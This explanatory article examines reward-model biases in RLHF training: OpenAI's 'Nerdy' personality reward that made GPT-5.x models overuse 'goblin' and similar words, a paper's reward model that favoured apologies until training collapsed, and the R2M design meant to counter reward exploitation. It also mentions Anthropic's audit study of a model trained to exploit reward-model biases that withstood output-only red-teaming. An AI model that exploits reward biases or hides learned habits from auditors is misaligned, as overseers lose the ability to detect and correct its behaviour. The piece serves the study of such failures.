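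From the fourth step onwards, the word can spread without the reward, because the model is learning it from examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI says developers may also reuse outputs as preference data. A new reward model could then learn to favour a word because an earlier reward had made it common in good responses, though OpenAI doesn't report finding this.

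There is reasonable evidence for both transfer within training and reuse, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Bogdanovici makes this complaint in a personal blog post, *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, and adds that users who imitate the model may feed its vocabulary back into it. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often "goblin" appears in ordinary conversations. That would be expensive with a model of this size, but a small one might be enough to show the effect.

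### The fixes, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. That drop came from withdrawing the personality's instructions, so it doesn't mean the model itself had changed. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. A filter catches only words that someone has already noticed, but removing the signal also takes away the incentive to settle on some other playful word.

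GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did even without that personality. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the instructions. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own training included the Nerdy reward before its removal, so the word could have come from that reward or from reused outputs.

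Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which forbids the model to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction suppresses the word without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

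The instruction also made the problem public. In a post included in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the researcher Ethan Mollick inferred from the instruction that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. He posted this on 28 April, a day before the official explanation. Some users had already seen the model do this. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, people running GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating work to AI agents, reported that it kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

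### An undisclosed reward

OpenAI doesn't disclose how it built the Nerdy reward. It could equally be a reward model with a scalar head, trained on examples of good and bad nerdiness, or a generative reward model, prompted with a written description of the personality. The case therefore shows what happened when a reward favoured a particular word, but it isn't evidence about architecture.

The fix would depend on whether the reward came from a judge working from a description or from a trained reward model. If the description included playful language and an appreciation of strangeness, a judge might reasonably give credit for a goblin, and the fix would be to rewrite the description. A trained reward model might have learned to favour the word from its preference pairs, and then the pairs would need changing. Neither possibility explains why the model used goblins in particular, when there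 are many other ways to be playful.

### A reward model that favoured apologies

The other case ended worse and is much less well documented. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. As a result, the policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed. The paper presents the case in one figure and its caption, with no scores, no count of apologies and no definition of "collapse".

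Huang and colleagues don't name the models in that run either. Their general description of RLHF has a reward model with the usual scalar head on the last token, which suggests this one had it too. The preference may come from refusals. When a prompt is dangerous, annotators tend to prefer a response that begins with an apology and declines to help, and a reward model could learn to score the apology itself highly. They don't investigate the cause, but a simple first check would be to count apologies among the preferred and rejected responses in the training data.

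A phrase that raises reward could come to appear in most of a policy's responses. If including the phrase adds a bonus b to any response's score, ideal RLHF training with the usual drift penalty, of strength β, multiplies the odds that a response contains it by e^(b/β). The table assumes that 1% of responses would contain the phrase without the bonus.

| Bonus | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the phrase |
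|---|---|---|
| β | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5β | 148 | 60% |
| 10β | 22,026 | 99.6% |

With β at 0.1, the bonus in the last row is one point, which is small compared with the 9- and 23-point gaps between the two answers about Jane's apples. A bonus of only about β would be enough to produce a rise like that of "goblin" after GPT-5.1. Real training rarely reaches this ideal, and the penalty may differ between developers, so the table shows roughly how steeply the effect grows with the bonus but is not an estimate for either case.

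An apology also fits into almost any response, whereas the word "goblin" needs a metaphor. The Nerdy reward was one of several signals and applied to a small part of training, while the apology bonus was presumably part of the main reward for the whole run.

The goblin habit was milder than a collapsed training run and harder to catch. OpenAI remarks that the goblins crept in without the falling test result or jump in a training metric that usually exposes a fault. Goblins are at least conspicuous in the text, but some learned habits are harder to find. In 2025 Anthropic described the exploitation of reward-model biases as a known issue in frontier models that contributes to sycophancy. To test auditing methods, it trained a model to exploit such biases, and the model withstood red-teaming by testers who could examine only its outputs.

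### Showing the reward model the policy's hidden states

Huang and colleagues use the apology case to argue for a different design, R2M. A reward model normally stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can drift towards text that the reward model scores badly. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's own hidden states. An attention module condenses them into one vector ĥ, which R2M mixes with the reward model's usual hidden state h at the last token:

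h_new = ω h + (1 − ω) ĥ

The head then computes the score from h_new. The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the policy. After each training step, R2M updates the head and the attention module and leaves the rest of the reward model frozen.

To show that the policy's hidden states contain useful information, the researchers took 100 prompts and, for each one, picked out by hand eight responses that exploited the reward and eight normal ones. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.67 among the exploiting responses, 0.75 among the normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. The separation is clear, but a reader could also spot responses full of apologies. An ordinary reward model's hidden states might separate the groups just as well, and the comparison doesn't include them.

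R2M improved the policies. With a Llama 3 policy and Skywork's second-generation Llama reward model, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.4% under standard training to 34.5%, and shortened responses by about 8%.

It is less clear that R2M would have prevented the apologies. For each prompt, it updates the reward model on a preference pair made from the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest. If an apology gets the highest score, the update labels it as the preferred response and may strengthen the bias. The updates evidently help on average, since accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy. But Huang and colleagues don't report repeating the collapsed run with R2M, which would have tested whether it prevents the fault they use to motivate it.
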